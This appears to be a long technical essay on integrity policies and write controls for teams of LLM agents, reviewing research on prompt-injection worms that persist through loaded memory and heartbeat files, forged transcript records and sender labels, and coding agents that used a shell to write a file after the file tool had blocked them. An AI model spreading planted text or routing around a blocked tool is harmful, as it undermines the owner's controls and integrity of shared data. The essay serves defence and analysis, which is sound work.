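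Some programs could not work under the rule. The system logger collects messages from low-level programs and writes them to a high-level log file, which is a flow that LOMAC is designed to stop. LOMAC therefore keeps a short list of trusted programs that it never demotes. The note-keeper has a similar job to the logger, so an owner who adopted this policy would want to exempt it too. But the logger is a fixed program that mostly copies text, while the note-keeper is a language model that might follow the text or be misled by it. An exempt note-keeper works under the ring policy, which lets the false claim through.

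Demotion can also interrupt a program partway through its work. Researchers at Stony Brook University call this self-revocation, in which a program loses privileges because of its own downgrade and then fails in ways its programmers never planned for. For example, a program might open a high-level file, read from a low-level one, and then be unable to finish writing the record it had begun. The researchers developed a policy that follows the actual flow of information to avoid such failures. SLIM, another Linux module, refuses the low-level read if it cannot safely withdraw the access the process already has.

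Refusing the read early is probably better for agents too. If the note-keeper has an unfinished job that needs write access to team memory, the harness can give that reason before the note-keeper opens the findings. An agent whose write is refused later without explanation may waste time retrying or look for another way to write the file.

Access that a process already holds can also defeat the policy. Linux lets a program map a file into memory and then change it without a system call for each change, and the early LOMAC could not intercept those changes. An agent might also keep a terminal session that it opened before its demotion. The harness has to close that session or lower the session's level, or the agent can still run commands in it at the old level.

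A descendant of LOMAC is more flexible. According to DragonFly BSD's *mac lomac.4* manual page, a program can start at a lower effective level and raise that level later. An agent could safely have that ability only until it reads low-level content, because nothing removes the content's influence from its context afterwards.

### How quickly labels fall

Biba noticed that under the low-water mark for objects, careless reading would eventually bring every subject and object down to the lowest level of anything they had accessed, an effect now known as label creep. Agents that retrieve notes from a large memory are especially prone to it, because one query can return many entries and a single untrusted entry is enough to lower the agent's integrity level.

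Suppose 5% of the entries in team memory are untrusted, and each entry that a query returns has an independent 5% chance of being one of them. A query that returns *n* entries then includes at least one untrusted entry with probability

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

With 10 entries the probability is about 40%, and with 20 it is about 64%. A planner that makes five queries of 10 entries each in a session has about a 92% chance of being demoted by the end. To keep the chance below 10% for one query of 10 entries, the owner would have to limit the untrusted share to about 1%.

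The effect compounds when agents write new notes from old ones. Suppose 5% of the original entries are untrusted, and each new note draws on 10 entries and takes the lowest integrity level among them. About 40% of the new notes are then untrusted. A second-round note that draws on 10 of these new notes depends indirectly on 100 original entries. If all 100 are different, it is untrusted with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

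Retrieved entries are not independent in practice, since a query tends to return entries on the same topic and entries from the web may cluster together. If each of 10 returned entries still has a 5% chance of being untrusted, the probability that at least one is untrusted is between 5% and 50%. It is 5% if untrusted entries always arrive ten at a time and 50% if no query ever returns two of them. Clustering therefore reduces the number of demotions. An attacker can increase it by writing text that matches a particular query, and the average across the whole memory is then a poor estimate of the risk for that query.

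The low labels that result from label creep still block writes to higher stores, so creep doesn't by itself let an attacker in. The danger is that they also block nearly all legitimate work, so the owner grants exemptions or approves every request without reading it. Keeping contexts separate and limiting retrieval by level can slow the decline in labels.

### Trust in more than one respect

A single number also puts all outside sources at the same level. The team might base a release on a supplier's list of software versions but not on a customer's email, while a reply to that customer should draw on the email. With only three levels, both sources would be at level 1 because they are external.

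Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) sets out a general model that can handle such cases. Denning wrote about secrecy, but the mathematics does not depend on it. Each piece of information belongs to a class. *A* → *B* means that information in class *A* may flow into class *B*, and *A* ⊕ *B* is the class of anything derived from both.

Denning argued that, to be consistent, a policy that allows information to flow from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C* must also allow it to flow from *A* to *C*, since a program could achieve the same thing in two steps. The combined class *A* ⊕ *B* must be the most permissive class that both *A* and *B* may flow into. If the set of classes is also finite and includes a class that can flow everywhere, the classes form a lattice. The team's three levels are a simple example, in which information may flow to an equal or lower level and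 ⊕ gives the lower of two levels.

The classes can also be sets. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and information that combines medical and financial records may flow only into places cleared for both. For integrity, a label could list the outside sources that influenced an entry, and an entry that combines two others would carry every source on either list. A note based on the supplier's list and a customer's email would carry {supplier, customer}. The harness could then accept entries labeled {supplier} for a release plan and refuse any whose label includes customer.

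The MITRE report combines levels with sets differently, giving each label a level and a set of areas, such as logistics or budget control. One label ranks at or above another only if its level is at least as high and its set includes all of the other's areas. Combining two labels keeps the lower level and only the areas they share. If one level 2 note covers packages and another covers prices, text derived from both stays at level 2 but has no areas left, so it could not support a decision about either. Extra dimensions therefore create new ways for labels to fall, and one is worth adding only if some action would treat two sources differently.

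Many papers draw the order the other way up, with the most trusted content at the bottom. They do this to combine integrity with secrecy. Secret information may flow only upwards, to places with equal or greater clearance, while Biba's rules let information flow only downwards. Reversing the integrity order makes both kinds of flow point upwards. If *c* is secrecy and *i* is integrity, the MITRE report orders the pairs as follows:

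(*c*, *i*) ≤ (*c*′, *i*′) if and only if *c* ≤ *c*′ and *i*′ ≤ *i*.

Some papers label untrusted content "high" and give combined inputs the highest of their labels instead of the lowest. The two conventions are equivalent, but a developer who copies a rule without checking whether "high" means trusted or untrusted may give a web page the owner's privileges.

Labels on written text can miss influence that leaves no text behind. In Denning's example of an implicit flow, a program sets *b* to 0 only if *a* is 0. If *b* starts out nonzero and stays nonzero, anyone who looks at *b* learns that *a* was not 0, even though the program wrote nothing.

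A team of agents could easily pass information through the absence of a file. Suppose the researcher creates a file named "hold" whenever it finds a security warning about a package, and the planner goes ahead with the release if there is no such file. If a web page persuades the researcher to ignore a warning, the page has influenced the release, but there is no file to label. Giving the folder a fixed integrity level solves this, because the planner has to read the folder to find it empty, and the harness can apply the policy to that read.

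### Noninterference

Biba's policies are rules for reading and writing, and noninterference describes the result that such rules are meant to achieve. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982 for secrecy, where it means that secret inputs do not affect what the public can observe. For integrity, it means that untrusted inputs do not affect trusted outputs.

To state this more exactly, choose a level ℓ and let *r* be a sequence of inputs to the system. Let purge(*r*) be the same sequence with every input below ℓ removed, and let out(*r*) be everything the system writes at level ℓ or above. The system satisfies noninterference for ℓ if, for every *r*,

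out(*r*) = out(purge(*r*)).

If the example team at level 3 repeated the day's work with every web page removed, the release settings should be exactly the same. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a fair comparison would fix the random choices or compare the probabilities of different outputs. A single difference would then show that the system fails the condition, but no number of matching runs could prove that the condition holds for every possible page.

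Qu and colleagues' condition for sound judgment is more lenient than noninterference, since it covers only insertions that do not alter the correct answer. Noninterference also rules out helpful influence. If the researcher learns from the web that a package has an urgent security fix, that finding must not affect the release. A team that uses the web to plan releases therefore cannot fully satisfy noninterference. It can at most confine outside influence to a few deliberate exceptions, which security researchers call endorsement.

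Even complete noninterference would not prevent every error. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, points out an asymmetry between secrecy and integrity: a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad information without having read any. A planner that has seen only owner-approved files might still invent a server address, which the harness would label as trusted. Level-based rules therefore always depend on some trust in the agents at the higher levels.

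### Clark and Wilson's alternative

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military and commercial security policies and argued that businesses needed a policy that wasn't based on levels. Companies worry mainly about fraud and error, and bookkeepers had dealt with both long before computers. They record each payment in two accounts that must balance, and they don't let the same person order goods, confirm the delivery and pay the bill. Computer security specialists met to discuss the argument in October 1987, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

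Clark and Wilson objected that integrity levels determine who may change data but not which changes are valid, so a clerk with the right level could enter any number. Levels also don't specify how outside data becomes trustworthy, although every business has to accept orders and invoices from strangers. Under Biba's strict rules, only a specially trusted program exempt from the policy can raise that data's level.

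Clark and Wilson's model protects important data by allowing only certain programs to change it. Someone must certify that each program takes the data from one valid state to another, and the system keeps a list of which people may run which program on which data. Other programs check that the data is still valid, and a log that nobody can erase records every change. A program that accepts outside input must either convert it into valid data or reject it, and the certification has to cover every possible input. The person who certifies a program may not run it, which is one form of what they call separation of duty.

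This suits the team's release settings well. The owner could remove the release agent's general permission to edit the file and give it one command for choosing a package server. The command would compare the proposed address with a list that only the owner can edit, reject any address not on it and log the attempt. The stranger's server is not on the list, so the command would reject it regardless of where the proposal came from. The planner could still choose among approved servers, which strict integrity would not allow.

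Team memory is much harder to protect in this way. A short program can decide whether an address is on a list, but nobody knows how to write one that decides whether an arbitrary sentence is a valid note. The note-keeper cannot take the place of such a program, because nobody can certify how a language model will behave on every possible input. A program can enforce a note's format and length and require a source, but a false claim can meet all of those requirements.

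Separation of duty is also somewhat less effective with agents. It works among people partly because a dishonest clerk needs a willing accomplice. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same note may well make the same mistake without colluding. A second agent adds more protection if it runs on a different model or consults a source the first did not use.

### Choosing for each store

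An owner can choose a different policy for each store. The choice depends mainly on whether the work requires content to move upwards. For example, nothing the agents produce needs to enter the instructions file, so strict integrity can apply there without blocking necessary work.

When content does have to move upwards and a short program can recognise a valid change, a certified command in the style of Clark and Wilson is the better choice. A program can usually do this for package servers, version numbers and spending limits. The command doesn't interfere with routine work, and it stops a bad value even if the labels are wrong. However, it can accept a value that is on the approved list but wrong for the occasion, such as an outdated version of a package.

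Free text that has to move to a higher integrity level, as in team memory, is the hardest case. Strict integrity would stop the work, and the ring policy would hide where the text came from. The most workable choice is probably to apply the low-water mark for objects to each entry separately and add a check before any action that matters. Web findings can then enter team memory at level 1, and the planner can read them. If a plan based on them calls for a change that the certified command does not cover, the harness blocks the change or asks the owner.

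The low-water mark policy for subjects suits agents with short jobs, because a new session restores their integrity level. It is much less suitable for a planner that would lose a week of accumulated context in a restart. If an agent must read low-integrity text and write to a higher-integrity store in the same job, the owner can split the job between two agents, but the text that passes between them still needs a label.

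The number of exemptions needed is a good practical test of the chosen policy. LOMAC could allow a few trusted programs because each was small and did a fixed job. If the owner has to exempt the note-keeper, the planner and the release agent, the team is effectively running the ring policy, even if it is documented as something else. The owner would learn this from a week of auditing before relying on the controls. Biba supported his recommendation by argument alone, and Fraser's experience was with ordinary programs, so the owner's count of refused operations is better evidence about a team of agents than either.

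## Restricting writes to shared configuration and memory

A policy has no effect unless some mechanism refuses the writes it forbids. In the example team, strict integrity applies to the instructions file, a certified command controls changes to the release settings, and each entry in team memory has its own integrity level. These controls work only if the harness knows which agent is writing and the agents have no other way to change the files.

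### Written rules and enforced permissions

The easiest restriction to add is a sentence in the instructions file. Claude Code reads such sentences from `CLAUDE.md`, but it enforces separate permission rules. A "deny" rule blocks a matching action, and an "ask" rule makes the agent wait for a person's approval. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measures how many written security rules have an enforced equivalent.

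Yan searched 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files for words such as "must" and "never", which produced 4,661 passages. A language model classed 870 of them as security rules and judged whether a built-in Claude Code control could apply each rule without extra code. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages. Under the strictest standard, which required a control to cover the action, its target, any condition and who must approve, only 4.4% of the security rules had a match (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). Looser standards raised the figure to about 16%.

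A deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command. No permission rule can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because permission rules match commands and file paths but don't check a commit's contents. An instruction's wording did not reliably indicate whether a permission rule could enforce it.

These figures don't show how many projects are unprotected. Yan left out hooks (scripts the harness runs before a tool call) and did not check which controls each project had enabled. The word search also missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of files. But someone who writes a rule in `CLAUDE.md` isn't told whether any software will enforce it.

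An owner can go through an instructions file line by line and turn rules into permissions where possible. The rule "Never change the package server without my approval" can become a permission because the certified command already enforces it, as long as no agent can edit the release settings directly. "Do not record unverified claims in team memory" has to remain advice, since permission rules cannot check whether a claim is verified.

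### What coding agents allow by default

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested write restrictions in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In some runs, a script issued tool calls in place of the model, which showed what the harness would block regardless of what a model decided. In others, a real model chose its own actions, with each test usually run five times.

By default, Codex CLI restricts writes with a sandbox enforced by the operating system, and Claude Code asks the user before writing outside the project folder. An unattended team of agents has nobody to answer, so its owner may be tempted to use "bypass" mode, which skips these questions. In that mode, a shell command could write outside the project folder in Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's file-writing tool still blocked such writes, but its shell tool allowed them. In all five runs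 with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, four times after the file-writing tool had blocked it. A check in one tool therefore protects a file only if no other tool can write to it.

All three agents could also rewrite their own settings file in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI could do so in its less permissive "edits" mode. The researchers did not show that the products adopted the changes. Li, Cui and colleagues, who catalogued 12 harnesses, found instead that Claude Code still asked for approval before such a change. The two teams may have tested different versions or modes, so an owner should repeat the test on the installed version.

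The tests also confirmed that all three products reload an agent's own notes at the next session. Deleting the memory file left a copy of the notes in the session transcript. When Li, Huang and colleagues added a forged record in the right format to the transcript and resumed the session, each product loaded it as a message from the user in eight of eight runs. Saved transcripts therefore need write restrictions too.

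Handing risky work to a sub-agent added no protection. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could.

### A restriction for each kind of store

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) proposes a defence called RTW-A, which includes different write rules for different kinds of store. RTW-A seals the files that define an agent's identity, policy or operating rules, so no agent can write to them at run time. Changes arrive through a separate channel, such as a signed update, where the owner signs each new version with a private key that no agent can reach and the harness checks the signature before loading the file.

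In the example team, the instructions file should be sealed, along with any settings that determine which files the harness loads. The operating system or a container should enforce the seal, because shell commands and package installers do not pass through the harness's file tool. The signature check then catches any change that gets past that enforcement. Once the files are sealed, agents can only suggest corrections to them. A signature shows who approved a file, so if the owner signs a change that the planner drafted from contaminated notes, the contamination becomes part of the sealed file.

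Task state, such as the release plan, changes too often for signed updates. Zha and Wang manage it with a lease, which gives an agent write access to file *f* for a fixed interval:

Lease(*f*) = [*t*₀, *t*₁].

The planner's lease might end when the release agent collects the plan, so that nothing the planner reads afterwards can alter a release already under way. Task state also must not contain future tool calls, permission changes or rules for later sessions. A harness can hardly detect these in free text, so the plan should be a form with fixed fields for the package, version and server. Ending a lease removes write permission but leaves the text in place, so the harness should archive the file and start the next task with an empty one.

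Long-term memory has two parts, a candidate store and a trusted store. Summaries, tool output and agents' notes may enter only the candidate store, which the harness does not load automatically. An entry *c* moves to the trusted store only if it passes a fixed test:

Promote(*c*) = 1 ⇔ Schema(*c*) ∧ SourceAllowed(*c*) ∧ ScopeAllowed(*c*) ∧ Auth(*c*) ≤ *A*ₘₐₓ ∧ TTL(*c*) ≤ *T*ₘₐₓ.

The entry must fit a set format, come from a permitted source and apply to a permitted scope. Its claimed authority (Auth) and lifetime (TTL) must stay within set limits. An agent can propose an entry but cannot approve one. Commands and open-ended instructions fail the format test, but the false claim about the package server could easily pass it, since "package source" followed by an address is a valid format. Stopping that claim depends on the source test, which relies on the harness's record that the claim came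 from the web.

Two separate stores do much the same work as an integrity level on every entry, but ordinary file permissions are enough to enforce them.

Separate namespaces extend this idea to the agents. Each agent has a folder or memory area that only it can write to, and the others may read the parts they need. If one agent goes wrong, the owner can discard its area without affecting the rest. Separate areas also prevent agents from overwriting each other's work. Li, Huang and colleagues found that a shell write replaced another party's recent edit in all three products, although real models usually avoided the problem by rereading the file first. Separate namespaces require separate system accounts or containers for the agents. They restrict only writes, so a note can still influence any agent that reads it.

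### Authenticating the writer

A rule that only the note-keeper agent may write to team memory fails if the researcher agent can pass itself off as the note-keeper. Li, Huang and colleagues had a sub-agent put a forged sender label in its report to the parent agent. Claude Code rewrote the label, and Gemini CLI enclosed the whole report in a format that kept the label from passing as real. In Codex CLI, the forged label looked the same as a genuine one, but the researchers did not test whether the parent model treated it as genuine.

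The harness should therefore identify the writer from the running process that makes the request, and ignore any claim of authorship in the text. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes a broker that does this. Each agent has a workload identity, a cryptographic credential that belongs to a program instead of a person. The broker gives the agent a short-lived token that lists the agent's permitted actions and works only with that identity. If the agent delegates part of its job, the broker issues a new token with the same permissions or fewer. The broker checks the token on every tool call, outside the model.

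Common agent frameworks leave write restrictions to the developer. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three provided any of the eight properties they looked for, which include tokens tied to one agent and permission checks outside the model. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, provided some of them.

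In tests, the broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 of 8,100 actions, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one credential. The average mostly reflects how narrowly the researchers defined each simulated task. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind.

In the one attack that succeeded, an attacker who could present another agent's identity could also use that agent's token. This is a danger when agents share an account. Li, Huang and colleagues found that one process could read secrets such as API keys from the environment variables of another process run by the same user. Agents therefore need separate accounts for authentication as well as for namespaces.

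### How a worm spreads through writable files

Zha and Wang developed their defence alongside a worm, which is text that makes each agent that reads it save it and pass it on. Their attacker could post a message in a channel that the agents read, or leave text in a document, but had no access to the agents' files or code. They tested three open-source frameworks on their own machines and have withheld the frameworks' names while the maintainers work on fixes.

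To find places where the text could survive, they wrote a program that traces every route in a framework's source code from a stored file to the model's context. It found 31 stores that the agent could write to and the harness later loaded: 11 in the first framework, 12 in the second and 8 in the third. The harness loaded 26 into the user prompt and five into the system prompt. Agents obeyed planted text more often when it was in the user prompt, but the paper describes the rates only as "high" and "lower".

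This result is consistent with the mind-virus experiments, in which text spread best when it was in an identity file that entered the system prompt. Those experiments compared that file with files that the harness did not load at all.

Heartbeat files were especially useful to the attacker. The harness reads them on a schedule to check for background work, so text in such a file re-enters the model's context without a user present. The agent then posts a message in a shared channel, another agent reads it and saves its own version, and the cycle repeats. Zha and Wang also used language models to reword the text so that its effect would survive summarization. They report that this helped but again give no figures.

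The worm spread from a single message over three hops in each framework and, in a separate three-hop chain, from one framework to another, all without further human action. In another test, an infected agent with few permissions passed the worm's text to an agent that could run code, which then carried out the attacker's instructions.

The reported success rate was 100% with both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the paper doesn't state the number of trials. Zha and Wang conclude that the weakness lies mainly in how agents are structured, whatever model they use. Two small, older models are weak evidence for that, especially since some newer models in the mind-virus experiments resisted similar text.

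They then changed the permissions in one framework:

| Permissions | Did the text persist? | Did it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| File writing and messaging | Yes | Yes |
| File writing only | Yes | No |
| Messaging only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

Only the minimal setting stopped both, and it also stopped the agents from doing their normal work. This pattern follows almost directly from the definitions, because an agent that cannot write has nowhere to save the text. But the third row matters in practice because it shows that a worm can still pass between agents through messages when every file is protected. The experiment only switched whole capabilities on or off, so it did not test the more useful option of letting agents write everywhere except to the files that the harness loads.

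### Where the RTW-A rule and its theorem differ

Besides sealed files, leases and promotion, RTW-A restricts reading. An exposed read puts a file's text into the model's context. RTW-A always allows opaque reads, in which an ordinary program examines the file and returns only a limited result, such as "valid" or "invalid".

For each file *f*, take the log of everything the agents did and keep only two kinds of event: exposed reads, *R*, and tainted writes, *W*, which may have introduced an attacker's influence. The log is safe for *f* if it has the form

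*R*\* *W*\*,

where the asterisk means "any number of". Reads may come before tainted writes, but never after one. The harness enforces this condition with the rule

Tainted(*f*) ∧ ExposedRead(*f*) ∧ HighCap ⇒ deny.

HighCap means the agent can still take high-risk actions, such as running commands, changing trusted memory or messaging other agents. A web page has no earlier write to check, so the agent may read it. The harness then marks the agent as contaminated and withholds high-risk actions until its context is reset or an outside check clears it.

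Zha and Wang prove that no attacker-controlled content can complete the sequence of tainted write, exposed read and high-risk action, however many agents or files it passes through. In their proof, the harness blocks the read if the content comes back through a file, and blocks the action if the content comes directly from outside. They assume that the harness checks every exposed read and high-risk action and can tell clean starting files from untrusted ones, that labels last across sessions, and that the model cannot clear its own labels.

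But the rule allows some reads that the condition forbids. Suppose the researcher writes the web page's claim to the findings file, and the note-keeper reads the file after losing its high-risk permissions. The condition forbids this read because it follows a tainted write in the log, but the rule allows it because HighCap is false. If the owner later replaces the contaminated file with a clean version, the old write remains in the log, so the condition still forbids reading the file, whereas the rule considers only the current version.

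The first case of the proof relies on the condition, so it does not cover the note-keeper's permitted read. This gap is easy to close, because the read contaminates the note-keeper and the harness then blocks any high-risk action, which breaks the sequence one step later. This argument holds only if the harness does not restore the permissions while the text is still in context and refuses high-risk actions outright. Elsewhere, RTW-A allows a person to approve a high-risk action, and one mistaken approval would complete the sequence that the theorem rules out.

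Zha and Wang claim that reads can be more dangerous than writes for agents and that this reverses the traditional view, but Biba's strict policy already banned reading from lower integrity levels. In practice, RTW-A works much like Biba's low-water mark policy for subjects. The paper's new contribution is its attention to time, since a harness may load a contaminated file weeks after the write.

The evidence that RTW-A works is mostly qualitative. Zha and Wang installed it in one framework and report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated and did not disrupt normal work. They don't say how many attacks or ordinary tasks they tested, or how much delay RTW-A added. The guarantee therefore depends on the theorem's assumptions, and the coding agents that Li, Huang and colleagues tested in bypass mode would not meet the requirement to check every access.

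### Blocking a path instead of a file

Mandatory access control checks every access against a central policy that the agents cannot change. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SEAgent. It needs each agent and database labelled in advance as trusted or unfiltered, and each tool labelled by what it does and how sensitive it is. As the agents work on a request, SEAgent records every message, tool call and result as an arrow in a graph. Before each tool call, it searches the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many trusted agents lie between them.

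This rule addresses the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. In the researchers' example, a malicious search agent asks a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent has permission to open it, but SEAgent traces the request to the search agent and blocks it. The researchers tested the rule only on this case because no large benchmark existed for such attacks.

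The evidence on prompt injection is broader. SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39% without a defence to zero. On another benchmark, attacks through poisoned databases succeeded 50% to 80% of the time against the undefended agent and never against SEAgent. The attacks were fixed, and the results depend on accurate labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected.

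SEAgent wrongly blocked two ordinary tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent these errors but also give anyone who can edit an article a route to sensitive tools. With SEAgent's memory component switched on, accuracy fell from 74% to 50% in tasks that needed two tools and rose slightly or moderately in the others. The researchers also ran a multi-agent benchmark, but with the labels and policies switched off, so the results don't show how the access rules would affect a team's work.

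SEAgent's labels do not change as the agents work, which is a problem for team memory. Labeling the whole store unfiltered prevents the planner from using a sensitive tool once it has read any note, while labeling it trusted lets the false claim through. SEAgent also allows any call that no rule forbids, so any path the owner overlooked stays open.

### Gates on individual memory entries

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each memory entry individually when an agent writes it, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent reuses it. The first three checks use a risk score from 0 to 1. The entry's source and history account for 44% of the score, and most of the rest comes from suspicious phrases. When an agent writes an entry, the system can reject it, quarantine it, add a warning or accept it.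 The threshold for moving an entry to shared memory is the strictest, at 0.34.

The published weights show how the score would treat the claim about the package server. Suppose the entry has a marker for an outside source and the label "external", which gives a source score of 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. One handoff between agents gives a history score of 0.18, and a writer with the default level of trust gives a distrust score of 0.5. The claim contains no suspicious phrases, so the total is

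0.24 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.18 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.25.

This is below 0.34, so the score alone would not keep the claim out of shared memory. A separate rule blocks it, along with any other entry labeled "external". If the note-keeper's summary states the claim without that label, the claim may get through.

Xiong and colleagues compared the full set of checks with a version that used the same risk score but filtered entries only at retrieval. In the experiments, eight agents, three of them attackers, worked through 200 tasks for three rounds. In a test based on AppWorld, a set of simulated app tasks, the share of successful tasks rose from 65.0% with retrieval filtering alone to 88.4% with the full set. The share of honest agents' answers that failed after retrieving poisoned memory fell from 21.6% to 0.1%. These results are good evidence for controlling writes and promotion as well as reads. In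 a separate test that removed one check at a time, removing the promotion check did the most harm, raising the share of damaged answers from 0.9% to 14.5%.

These results depend heavily on feedback that a real team would rarely have. After each task, MAPLE-Guard checked the result against the benchmark's answer key and adjusted its trust in the entries involved. Without that feedback, task success fell from 88.4% to 67.7% and damaged answers rose to 16.3%, little better than retrieval filtering that had the feedback. The attackers also did not know about the defence.

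MAPLE-Guard's performance varied across tasks. In a test with the same model family, attacks through tools still damaged 56.1% of honest agents' answers under MAPLE-Guard, compared with 32.3% under PIGuard, a detector that screens retrieved text. With 50 agents, MAPLE-Guard reduced the damage only from 24.3% to 21.8%. When there was no attack, it lowered task success by at most 1.5 percentage points.

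### What an authorised writer can still do

The owner can now assign a restriction to every store in the example team. Each agent runs under its own account, and team memory has two parts.

| Store | Who can write | How the restriction works |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions file | Owner | Signed updates only; read-only for all agents |
| Release settings | Owner; release agent through the certified command | The command accepts only servers on the owner's list |
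| Release plan | Planner | Lease ends when the release agent collects the plan; fixed fields |
| Trusted team memory | Harness | An entry must pass the promotion test |
| Candidate memory | Note-keeper | Own account; the harness does not load it automatically |
| Findings file | Researcher | Own account and folder |

A hijacked researcher can now fill the findings file with false claims but cannot change any other store directly. The note-keeper may still copy the claim about the package server into candidate memory. The promotion test should reject the claim because of its source. If the planner reads it anyway, the certified command rejects the address.

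Other false claims can do harm without breaking any of these restrictions. Suppose the note-keeper reads on a web page that the newest version of a package corrupts data and that everyone should stay on the previous one, which in fact has a security flaw. It records the advice in candidate memory. The planner looks it up while preparing a release and enters the older version in the plan. Both versions are on the approved list, so the release agent installs the flawed one, even though every agent has proved its identity and written only where it was allowed to.

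Ji and colleagues demonstrated a similar failure in CaMeL, which fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted text. A homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message, so the agent performed the requested action but gave access to the attacker.

Under RTW-A, the planner would need someone's approval to send the plan after reading the candidate entry. That would stop the flawed release, but the owner would have to review every plan that used anything from the web. To hold back only the doubtful part, the harness would need to trace the version number to a web page after the note-keeper had summarised the page and the planner had reworded the summary.

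## How summaries and other transformations hide the source of content

A summary leaves out whatever seems unimportant, and the source of a sentence usually seems less important than its content. So by the time advice from a stranger's web page to stay on an older version of a package reaches the release agent, it is only a version number in a form, with no record of the web page.

### Five changes that hide a source

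Several changes can make a sentence look more trustworthy than its source, and a control that stops one may miss the others. The table shows five such changes to the advice about the package.

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The attribution disappears | "A blog post claims that the newest version corrupts data." | "The newest version corrupts data." |
| A claim becomes a rule | "The newest version may corrupt data." | "Always install the previous version." |
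| The scope widens | "Stay on the previous version for Friday's release." | "Stay on the previous version." |
| A trusted tool repeats the claim | "From a web page: the newest version corrupts data." | "Team memory search result: the newest version corrupts data." |
| Repetition looks like agreement | "The findings file, team memory and the release plan all repeat one blog post." | "Three sources confirm that the newest version corrupts data." |

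A claim can gain authority when its attribution is dropped, even though the edit looks harmless. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when a model turns an agent's history into lasting notes, a step called consolidation. They wrote 350 pairs of histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated something directly, while in the other the same statement came only from a tool, a third party or the assistant, and the user never adopted it. They ran both histories through seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory products, and used seven models with each set.

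In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims came out with more authority than their source allowed. This happened in 17.8% of cases on average, ranging from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average understates the problem because the memory writers left out most of these claims. They kept only 26%, and about two-thirds of those had gained authority, while the one combination that scored zero had kept none.

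When the researchers told the writer only that it had to keep the claim, the claim gained authority in 55.8% of cases. When they also told it to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement, the figure fell to 9.9%, and the writer kept almost as many claims. The note-keeper's prompt should include the second instruction, though about one claim in ten would still gain authority.

Summaries also remove the words that mark a claim as doubtful. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, a casual remark that a colleague had become an administrator. Both stored it as a plain fact every time, while a store that kept each message word for word never did. Kwon then showed different wordings of the false claim to an agent that controlled access. With a flat statement, all five models wrongly granted 81% of requests, and adding "a user states"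 made a clear difference to only one of them. With "probably", "rumor has it" and similar wordings, the rate was between 0% and 40%. "Reportedly" gave little protection because most models treated it as a flat statement. The scenarios were few and built by hand, so the comparison between wordings matters more than the percentages.

A claim can also become a different kind of statement. The benchmark *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) records whether a stored claim has become a preference, a fact or a procedure, and scores this separately from lost attribution. Separate scores make sense because a claim can keep its source and still become a rule that nobody approved, as in "according to a blog post, always install the previous version".

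The new rule may even appear to come from the user. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined cases where an assistant proposes something and the user never accepts it. In two real personal agents running on a Qwen model, turning on memory made the agent wrongly assume agreement more often, by 14 percentage points in one and 11 in the other. In the example team, the planner might suggest skipping a test and get no answer from the owner. If team memory later lists the suggestion as the owner's preference, it rises from level 2 to level 3 authority even though the owner never agreed to it.

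Widening the scope can turn a correct statement into a wrong one. The owner may have had a good reason to stay on the previous version for Friday's release, and the note is harmful only because it omits the date. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, concludes that legitimate information often becomes unsafe when an agent reuses it with more persistence, authority or scope than its original conditions justified.

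Whether a trusted tool adds anything to a claim depends on what the tool did. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) offers a definition that settles most cases. The warrant of a proposition *P* is

warrant(*P*) = ⟨*O*, *I*⟩,

where *O* is the set of observations that support *P* and *I* is the set of inference rules that lead from them to *P*. A step strengthens *P* only if it adds a new observation or a newly validated rule. A search of team memory does neither, so its result deserves no more trust than the entry it found. A program that installed the newest version and checked the data afterwards would add an observation.

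Under the same definition, repeating a claim adds no evidence for it. The findings file, team memory and the release plan each support the claim with the same single observation, the blog post, so combining their sets of observations still gives only that post. Independent evidence helped in another of Kwon's tests, where an agent could compare the false claim with a staff directory and all three models tested made every decision correctly. The directory was reliable by design, so this result doesn't cover a second source that is out of date or copied from the first.

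### How compaction can forge the user's approval

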